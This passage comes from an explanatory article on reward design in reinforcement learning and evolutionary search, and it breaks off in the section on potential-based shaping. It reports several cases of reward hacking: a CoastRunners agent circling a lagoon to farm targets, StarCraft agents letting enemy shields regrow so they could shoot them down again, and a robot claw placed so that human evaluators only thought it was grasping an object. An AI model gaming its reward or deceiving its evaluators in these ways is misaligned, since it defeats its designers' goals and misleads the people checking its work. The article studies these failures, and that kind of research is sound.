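# Reward functions in deep reinforcement learning and evolutionary search: how they fail, and what happens without them

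## Reward, fitness and two ways a reward can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a video game, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number computed by a rule called the reward function, which somebody has to write. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Evolutionary search is a different family of methods that can train the same networks on the same tasks. It makes many variants of a candidate, scores each one, and builds the next round from those that scored well. The score is the candidate's fitness, and the rule that computes it is the fitness function.

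Either way, the training reward is a number used as a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. If an agent behaves badly after training, the reward may have been wrong, or the reward may have been fine and the search for its maximum got stuck. These faults need different fixes, but they can produce the same behavior.

### Returns and policy gradients

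Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains. At each step t, the agent observes a state Sₜ, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, θ.

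The agent's aim is to collect reward over time rather than at the next step only. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost in full when it is close to 1. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9. The discount factor also determines how much larger a distant reward must be to outweigh a nearby one.

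A policy-gradient method improves the policy by nudging the weights in whatever direction raises the expected return. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The agent runs through one complete episode, meaning one trial from start to finish. For each step of the episode the algorithm works out the return from that step onwards, and then applies

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

The ∇ term gives the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable in that state, and α is the size of the step. The update multiplies this step by the return, so a high return makes the action much more likely, a low positive return makes it slightly more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the update makes the episode's whole course of events more likely if its discounted rewards sum to a positive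 number, and less likely otherwise.

In Santana's running example, a rabbit on a grid of four cells moves east for no reward, north onto a carrot for +10, then west onto a hazardous cell for −100. If the episode stopped there and γ were 0.9, the returns from the three moves would be −72, −80 and −100. REINFORCE would make all three moves less likely, including the one that found the carrot, because the return from that move includes the later penalty. Over many episodes this evens out, since the rabbit sometimes eats the carrot and then goes elsewhere, but the individual updates are very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the expected return from that state, so that the update strengthens only actions that turned out better than expected. With suitably shrinking steps, REINFORCE is guaranteed to converge, but only to a local optimum, which is a policy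 that no small change improves and that may be far from the best one.

### The evolutionary loop, in two versions

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, measures the fitness of each, selects the better ones, alters them at random to produce offspring, and repeats the cycle. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011) points out that the method requires little beyond a way of encoding candidates and a fitness function. It does not require derivatives.

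*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a deliberately simple genetic algorithm (GA) to train game-playing networks with more than four million weights. For Atari games, it began with about a thousand networks with random weights. Each played an episode, and its fitness was the sum of the episode's rewards, which is the final game score. The best 20 became parents, and the algorithm discarded the rest. It then made a thousand children for the next generation, each by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding a little noise to every weight, θ′ = θ + σε, where ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the mutation. It also kept an unaltered copy of the best network so far, a practice called elitism. Because a mediocre network can have one lucky game, the algorithm ran the top ten candidates through 30 more episodes before choosing the elite.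 Unlike many genetic algorithms, it did not mix the weights of two parents.

An evolution strategy (ES), at least in the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, has no lasting population. It keeps a single set of weights θ. In each round it draws n noise vectors ε₁ to εₙ, builds the n variants θ + σεᵢ, runs each variant for an episode and records its total reward Fᵢ. Then it moves the weights:

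θ ← θ + (α / nσ) (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

The bracket is a sum of the random perturbations, each multiplied by the reward it earned. Suppose there is only one weight, and raising it by one unit of noise gives a score of 5, while lowering it by the same amount gives 3. The sum is 5 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 2, so the weight goes up. Salimans and colleagues draw their noise in mirrored pairs like this, so each pair of trials compares a change with its opposite. They also replace the raw scores with ranks, which keeps one outlier from dominating the update.

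The GA keeps the particular networks that scored well, whereas the ES discards every variant it has tried and keeps only the shifted centre. The ES therefore maximises the average score of the networks around θ, which is a smoothed version of the original objective. For this reason, Such and colleagues class ES with the gradient methods and present their GA as gradient-free. Both algorithms need some variants to score better than others, because otherwise there is no basis for selection. ES is not limited to small networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune all the weights of billion-parameter language models.

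### How much of the reward each optimiser uses

The REINFORCE and ES formulas are similar because both multiply a random deviation by the score that followed it. REINFORCE adds fresh noise to the actions at every step, while ES adds noise to the weights once and then plays the whole episode with the altered network.

Reinforcement learning can therefore learn from the reward at each step and when it came, while the ES uses only the total. The rabbit's total of −90 doesn't show which move was to blame. Moriarty and colleagues call this the difference between explicit and implicit credit assignment. Temporal-difference methods, the branch of reinforcement learning they use for comparison, estimate the future reward from each state and correct that estimate using the estimate for the next state. This assigns credit to individual decisions. In simple evolutionary systems, a bad decision disappears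 only because the policies that contain it leave fewer offspring.

The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes evolutionary search as wasteful because it ignores what an agent could learn during a trial. An agent could learn that moving left in a particular state is bad as soon as it has done so, but an evolutionary algorithm waits until the trial ends and judges the policy as a whole. There are also very many policies to search. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ, so even a toy problem with six states and four actions has 4,096.

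The coarse signal is a handicap on short tasks with informative rewards, but it may be an advantage on long ones where reward arrives late. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a simple policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in the episode, because every step contributes its own randomness, whereas the corresponding term for ES does not depend on episode length. Discounting reduces this noise in reinforcement learning but introduces bias whenever actions have lasting effects. Moriarty and colleagues describe an agent whose sensors cannot distinguish two situations. Credit for a single decision then averages over circumstances that call for different actions, so it may be better to credit longer stretches of behaviour.

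Evolutionary systems sometimes use more than the total reward. Some of the systems in Moriarty and colleagues' survey evolve single decision rules or neurons rather than whole policies. In a learning classifier system, for instance, each rule has a strength and passes part of it back to the rules that triggered it, much as a temporal-difference method passes back value.

Moving a reward from one step of an episode to another does not change the undiscounted total, so it makes no difference to ES, though it can make a large difference to a reinforcement learner. But if the wrong behaviour earns the highest total, the reward is wrong under either method.

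### Optimiser and signal are separate choices

So far the score has measured success at the task, but it can measure other things. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes novelty search, an evolutionary method that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards the goal. Such and colleagues ran novelty search by replacing fitness with novelty in their otherwise unchanged GA. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) similarly replaces Fᵢ in the ES update with a novelty score.

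Researchers can do the same in reinforcement learning. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 standard environments, including the Atari games, with no reward from the task. The agents earned reward for reaching situations they predicted badly, which is a common way to quantify "curiosity".

| Optimiser | Signal: fixed reward for the task | Signal: novelty or curiosity |
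|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | REINFORCE on the game score | Agents trained on prediction error alone |
| Evolution | GA or ES on the total reward of an episode | Novelty search, with a GA or an ES |

As the table shows, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can each be goal-driven or open-ended, although evolution is often described as open-ended and reinforcement learning as goal-driven. Most evolutionary search sits in the left-hand column. Lehman and Stanley note that a fitness function normally measures progress towards an objective, and they offer novelty search as a departure from this. An agent that runs on curiosity alone is still doing reinforcement learning, because it maximises a reward, even though that reward isn't derived from the task. Comparing novelty search with an ordinary reinforcement learner therefore changes both the optimiser and the signal, so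 if novelty search performs better, the result does not show which change was responsible.

The columns also overlap. Conti and colleagues also tried versions of ES that average the reward and the novelty score, and one that shifts weight towards novelty when the reward stops improving.

### Misspecification and deception

A reward is misspecified when the behaviour that maximises it is not the behaviour the designers want. Better optimisation does not help, because a perfect optimiser would find the unwanted behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the proxy reward by doing something that fails the true objective.

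Deception is a different fault, in which the reward is right at its maximum but following its increases leads the search into a dead end. The term comes from evolutionary computation, where David Goldberg used it in 1987 for problems in which good small pieces of a solution do not combine into the best whole. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Their definition is convenient, but it makes deception hard to distinguish from ordinary difficulty, so the narrower sense is more useful for diagnosing a particular failure.

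They illustrate this with the woven finger trap. The goal is to get one's fingers out, but pulling them apart, which looks like progress, tightens the trap. One has to push them together first. A reward for the distance between the fingers would be highest when they are free, but it would penalise the push needed to free them. The pushed-together position is a stepping stone, meaning an intermediate position that may score badly itself but from which the goal can be reached.

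Evolutionary computation researchers have disagreed about how much deception matters in practice. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think its importance is exaggerated, and one, Whitley, who concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those with some deception. Conti and colleagues give a further reason to take deception seriously in reinforcement learning, which is that the agent's own actions determine its training data. An agent that pursues the rewards it has already found will mostly collect data about those, and may never discover that something else gives a higher reward.

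### A pit worth +5 and a pit worth +20

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a small teaching tool in which both faults arise from editing one number. The agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach the goal in the bottom right, eight steps away by the shortest route. Two cells are walls, and two others are pits, each four steps from the start. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The discount factor is 0.95.

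The agent learns by Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that keeps a table of estimated returns for each of the four moves in each cell. After each step, it shifts the entry for the move it just made towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the new cell. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal by roughly one cell per visit. The agent moves at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the move with the highest entry.

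With the pit's reward changed from −10 to +5, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten of Jueng's runs, each with a different random seed. It also did so in all ten runs with the reward at +20. Anyone watching would say that the agent had learned to like pits and that the reward was to blame both times.

Calculating the discounted returns leads to a different answer. The route to the goal has seven steps at −0.1 and then +10, which is worth 6.38 from the start after discounting. The route to a pit has three steps at −0.1 and then the pit's reward R, which is worth 0.857R − 0.285. For R = 5 the pit route is worth about 4.0, so the optimal policy still goes to the goal. For R = 20 it is worth 16.86, so the optimal policy heads for the pit. The two routes are worth the same at R = 7.774.

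With the pit at +20, the agent found the best policy for the reward as written, but the reward was misspecified. With the pit at +5, the reward was correct and the agent failed to find the best policy. The pit is near the start and ends the episode, and every training episode ended in a pit before the goal's +10 could propagate back through the table. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and premature convergence to a local optimum. It is also deception in the narrow sense, since the reward's maximum is in the right place but the nearest increase leads away from it. Jueng reports having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking.

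The two failures need different fixes. More exploration should repair the +5 agent, because Q-learning with a full table converges on the correct values if it keeps trying every move in every cell. With more exploration, the +20 agent would still head for the pit, with more accurate estimates of what the pit is worth, so the only fix is to change the reward. Replacing Q-learning with a genetic algorithm might, with luck, help the +5 agent, but it would not help the +20 agent.

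Misspecification, as defined here, concerns only the top of the ranking, so a reward can be right at the top and badly wrong lower down. A reward of +5 for falling into a pit leaves the maximum in the right place, but it ranks a quick fall above a long and fruitless wander, which is presumably not what the designer intended. Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the return is 9.3 for reaching the goal and R − 0.3 for falling into a pit, so falling becomes better than reaching the goal when R exceeds 9.6 instead of 7.774. A pit reward of +9 is therefore misspecified at a discount factor of 0.95 but not at 1.

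The bigger difficulty is that telling the two cases apart requires comparing the agent with the optimal policy. Jueng could do this because a computer can work out the optimal policy exactly on 25 cells. For an Atari game or a walking robot, the optimal policy is usually unknown, so the evidence has to come from other searches. If another search finds a behaviour that scores higher on the same reward, and the designers like it, the earlier agent was stuck. If the designers dislike all the highest-scoring behaviours found, the reward is more likely at fault, though the searches that found nothing better may also have been stuck.

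## Why a reward function is hard to write

Few tasks are like Jueng's grid world, where the designer could write a correct reward with three numbers and check it by calculation. Some goals cannot be expressed as a number at each step. Others can be, easily, but an agent reaches them too rarely to learn from them. Designers also leave things out, and they tend to adjust the numbers until one particular agent behaves as intended, even though the reward may still be wrong.

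### Can one number per step express the goal?

Reinforcement learning leans on an idea that Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis: anything people mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

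1. Completeness. Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity. Preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
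5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that every history has a utility, u. That already yields a reward of a sort, since the designer could pay the agent at each step whatever that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But such a reward depends on everything that has happened. Practitioners normally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the fifth condition supplies it. If h is a history and t is a step placed in front of it, then

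u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the discounted return of the previous section, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Ordinary goals can violate these conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while averaging no more than one scuffed wall a day. A cautious route delivers 10 parcels with no scuffs, and a fast route delivers 20 with two scuffs. The cautious route is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. If a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot goes out, the cautious route averages 5 parcels, while the fast route averages 10 parcels and one scuff. The fast route is now within the limit, so it is better. The independence condition rules out this reversal, so no reward function represents the goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues show with a more abstract example that goals with a limit on an average can violate both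 independence and continuity.

Completeness is also open to doubt. A person may have no view on how much justice is worth how much mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this its main reservation about the reward hypothesis, arguing that a single reward can only encode goals whose parts can all be compared and measured on one scale.

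*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known counterexamples. One is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes those four score higher than every other policy. If the agent may start in any cell, and always-left and always-up both earn the maximum, then left and up must be equally good moves in every cell. A path that zigzags between left and up therefore also earns the maximum, even though the designer wanted to rule it out.

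The state here does not record the agent's previous move. If it did, a simple penalty for changing direction would express the task. Bowling and colleagues trace this type of counterexample to the fifth condition and note that enlarging the state can repair it. Enlarging the state also works for some attitudes to risk. An agent that wants a steady total may need to know how much reward it has already received before it can choose the next one, so its state has to include that amount.

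The problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets in each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found, more worryingly for a designer, that a task can be expressible with a separate reward in each of several environments but not with a single reward across all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will end up in may therefore be unable to write a reward that works in all of them.

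### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues defend the hypothesis that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their argument depends more on the environment than on the reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them and mislead rivals about where they are. These abilities don't need separate rewards, because in a rich enough environment minimising hunger requires all of them. The strongest evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end. Earlier researchers had tried to formalise openings, shape and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them from the one signal, and the same method produced a different set of abilities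 in chess. Silver and colleagues infer that intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. For example, maximising a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected might eventually require an agent to understand tides, use vehicles and build a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that most real decisions involve several objectives, and that collapsing them into one number loses information. The usual way to collapse them is a weighted sum. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the balanced one scores 4. No weighting selects the balanced policy, even though plenty of designers would want it.

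This objection works well against weighted sums but less well against single rewards in general. A reward given at the end of the episode, equal to the lower of the two totals, would select the balanced policy. Even this kind of reward cannot express some preferences, such as a strict ranking in which the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. Vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective, are more expressive. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can pick out any set of deterministic policies. According to Bowling and colleagues, using them means giving up at least one of the five conditions.

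The second half of the reply seems to me the more important in substance, and it does not depend on the mathematics.

The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips consumes every available resource to do so. Silver and colleagues are optimistic about the abilities a pebble collector would develop, while Vamplew and colleagues warn about how it would behave. Both views can be right, but if almost any reward produces a capable agent, an agent's capability is no evidence that its designer chose the right reward.

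### Goals that are too rare to train on

A reward for winning at Go is easy to define. It comes only once per game, but AlphaZero could learn from it because it played against itself, so one side won every game. In most other tasks, an agent can't count on having successes to learn from.

NetHack, a text-based dungeon game first released in 1987, is the standard example. To win, a player must descend through about 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies must start again in a new dungeon. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent will never produce one, so a reward for winning alone gives it nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. *The NetHack Learning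 Environment* (2020), which introduced the software that most of this research uses, questioned whether a reward based on score could train agents to finish the game.

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly instead of making progress.

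In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the organisers (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) report that they sometimes saw entries deliberately restricted to the top levels of the dungeon. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but it probably also explains why so many of them starved. The three best entries overall were hand-written programs with no learning at their core. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). Its programmers chose to have it wait there, so a proxy can mislead people as easily as it misleads a training algorithm.

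Dharna and colleagues present the case as a proxy that stopped being a good measure once it became a target. That is fair, but camping was also far from the best way to maximize the score. Human games that end in a win average 6.98 million points, while AutoAscend's median was 5,300. By the test in the previous section, this looks at least partly like deception, because the tactics that raise the score quickly near the start do not lead to the much larger scores further on. The score is also an unreliable measure of success, since some experts win while deliberately keeping it low.

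In later work, the NetHack score remains a poor measure of good play. In *MaestroMotif* (2024), several score-maximising agents, including one that learned by imitating an expert, did poorly on navigation and interaction tasks that NetHack players care about. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains on the change in score, but reports a separate measure of progress through the game because the score is unreliable.

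### Requirements that nobody writes down

Even when a goal can be expressed and is reached often enough to learn from, the designer may forget to specify part of it. Experts are prone to this because they no longer think to state what they know best. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center had this problem when they used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. One controller used the coils in a way that strained the machine. A human operator would have avoided this without being told, but the reward did not penalise it.

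DeepMind (2020) attributes failures of this kind to the specification rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. Writing a longer list is not enough to fix the specification, because some penalties are hard to set even when the designer remembers to include them. It is hard to decide, for example, how many points a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Designers also leave out situations they have never imagined. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot whose reward depends on the type of terrain it crosses. The designer had only ordinary terrain in mind, so when the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, the label produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into the lava.

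Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping objectives separate would help here. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that it has no basis for making this trade-off and call a person or shut down. This works only if animal safety was already among the objectives.

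### Tuning by trial and error

In practice, people write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true objective is for the agent to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, so it has to travel back and forth. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true objective is one such function, which gives a reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

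Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents stayed fed for an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. When four learning algorithms were compared on a smaller set of 107 functions, the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25.

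Not all of this is overfitting in the usual sense. As the pit example showed, changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal under a reward function, so some of these functions may have specified different tasks at different discount factors. This does not explain the results for the learning rate or the choice of algorithm, where the correlations were just as weak.

The second part of the study gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They earned $40, with a $10 bonus for a top-ten agent. All had some training or research experience in reinforcement learning, though "expert" is generous for a group that included seven undergraduates. Two results stand out:

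| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the final reward encode the task in every layout of food and water? | No for 16 of 30 people (53%) |
| Had the person discarded a reward that worked better with another standard algorithm? | Yes for 15 of the 22 people to whom the test applied (68%) |

The 68% figure for overfitting deserves some caution. A person counted as overfitting if any of their earlier rewards beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps under any of three standard algorithms. Training ran for a million steps, so the margin was only 2% of the maximum, and each person had several rewards that might exceed the final one by that much. Participants also had no reason to want a reward that worked with other algorithms, since the bonus depended only on their own agent. Still, some gaps were very large. One person tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, then submitted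 one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

The 53% is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on any learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the optimal policy for the true objective. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but 47% passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% failed.

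Most participants made the mistake of ranking the four situations from worst to best and giving each a matching number, without considering how the numbers would add up over an episode. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking looks sensible, but these rewards make standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step and never risks the penalties of the trip to the food. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. Nearly all participants (97%) added intermediate rewards, even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the true objective alone.

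The study covers one toy task, but its result complicates comparisons between optimisers. If researchers tuned a benchmark's reward with one algorithm, another may do worse because the reward does not suit it. This applies to comparisons of reinforcement learning with evolution as well as those within reinforcement learning. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and measure success, and the other as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm.

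### Learning the reward from people's comparisons

If people are bad at writing rewards, they may be better at recognising what they want. In a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from many such choices. It assigns each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the choices, where the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is

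exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the learned reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. Nobody has to assign numerical rewards, which avoids the mistake that most of Booth's participants made.

The method still depends on what the person can see. In one experiment, evaluators watched through a single camera as an agent learned to grasp an object with a robot claw. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The learned reward had captured the evaluators' judgements well enough, but those judgements were based on how the scene looked rather than where the object was. Better cues solved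 the problem for this claw, but someone had to notice it first, and that is harder when the evaluator cannot easily check the work. The learned reward is also only an estimate, and optimising it too hard causes other errors, which a later section covers.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning treats it as the definition of the task. The agent considers many possible true rewards and estimates how likely a designer with each goal would have been to write this reward, given the environments the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

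In the lava example, the training environment contained no lava, so the designer would have written the same reward whether or not they minded the agent crossing it. The reward therefore leaves the agent uncertain about whether lava is bad. If the agent gives weight to the worse possibilities when it plans, it goes around the lava.

Booth's study partly supports the premise. Many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layouts and wrong for the hard ones, but about one reward in six was wrong even in the easiest layout. An agent that relied on those rewards as evidence about familiar situations would be misled. Caution also has a drawback, because an agent that avoids whatever its designer did not foresee will avoid harmless novelties too, including shortcuts the designer would have welcomed.

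### Reward code written by language models

Researchers have used evolutionary methods to search for reward functions since at least 2010. Language models made the search far more flexible, because they can write a reward as a program and revise it in response to results. The best-known system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which runs an evolutionary search over reward functions. It gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka then trains a policy on each one with reinforcement learning. It scores the trained policies with a separate fitness function that measures success at the task, keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest, and gives GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each part of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations, and the cycle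 repeats.

*Eureka*'s rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is strong evidence that a language model can take over the tuning of rewards, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what a reward should be for, because the fitness function already specified the goal. If the fitness function omits the strain on a machine's coils, every reward that survives the search may omit it too. The search also risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, since it selects rewards for how well they work with one learning algorithm.

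Many tasks have no adequate fitness function. For tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define, *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) has people compare the trained agents' behaviour and uses their judgements as the fitness. The language model still writes the code, but the search depends on what people can tell from watching, as in the claw example.

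## Intermediate rewards that change the task

Nearly everyone in the Hungry Thirsty study added rewards for intermediate steps. These were unnecessary there, but as Booth and colleagues note, a reward that matches the task exactly is often sparse, meaning the agent receives it too rarely to learn much from it. If the designer also rewards each step nearer the goal, the agent has something to learn from in its first episode. In this practice, called reward shaping, the agent trains on the task's own reward, the base reward, plus an extra one, but the designer still judges the result by the base reward alone. Curiosity bonuses are also added rewards, but the agent receives them for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for making progress.

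The agent may be able to keep collecting the extra reward without ever finishing the task, much as the NetHack agents collected points on the early levels.

### Points that grow back

The best-known case is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well and trained a reinforcement learning agent on it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

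The agent circled because the reward was misspecified rather than because the search got stuck. Circling in the lagoon earns more than completing the course normally can, so a better optimiser would have had no reason to go back to racing. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. To see the problem with the scoring rule, one has to know where the targets are and that they reappear.

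Something similar happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy, and they rewarded damage along the way. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the challenge, the whole team receives a reward at each step for the health and shield points it has just removed from enemies. The designers scaled the rewards so that an episode's total should not exceed 20, but some enemies' shields regrow after a period without damage, which can push the total higher. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. Instead of finishing off an enemy, they repeatedly let its shields recover and shot them down again. The researchers later patched the exploit.

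In both games the agent gains reward for an achievement and loses nothing when the achievement is undone. The same flaw had appeared in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent rode in circles because it gained reward for moving toward the goal and lost none for moving away.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose an agent starts at a checkpoint, ten steps from the finish of a course. Finishing gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To encourage the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time it arrives at the checkpoint. A four-step loop leads from the checkpoint back to itself. The discount factor is 0.99.

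Going straight to the finish is worth 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1. Going round the loop forever pays 1 on the fourth step, the eighth, the twelfth and so on, which is worth

0.99³ + 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹¹ + … = 0.99³ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.6

The optimal policy is therefore never to finish. The prize for finishing would have to be about 27 for the agent to prefer it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would finish, because the loop is worth only 2.1 and finishing is worth 3.9. Higher discount factors make the loop more attractive relative to finishing. A genetic algorithm that adds up the rewards of a 200-step episode would also favor looping, giving that policy a fitness of 50 and the finishing policy a fitness of 10.

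Giving the bonus only once stops it from accumulating, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time milestone bonuses can still change which course of action is best. Here, one lap followed by the finish is worth about 9.7, so the optimal agent makes a pointless lap first.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem altogether. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, typically higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

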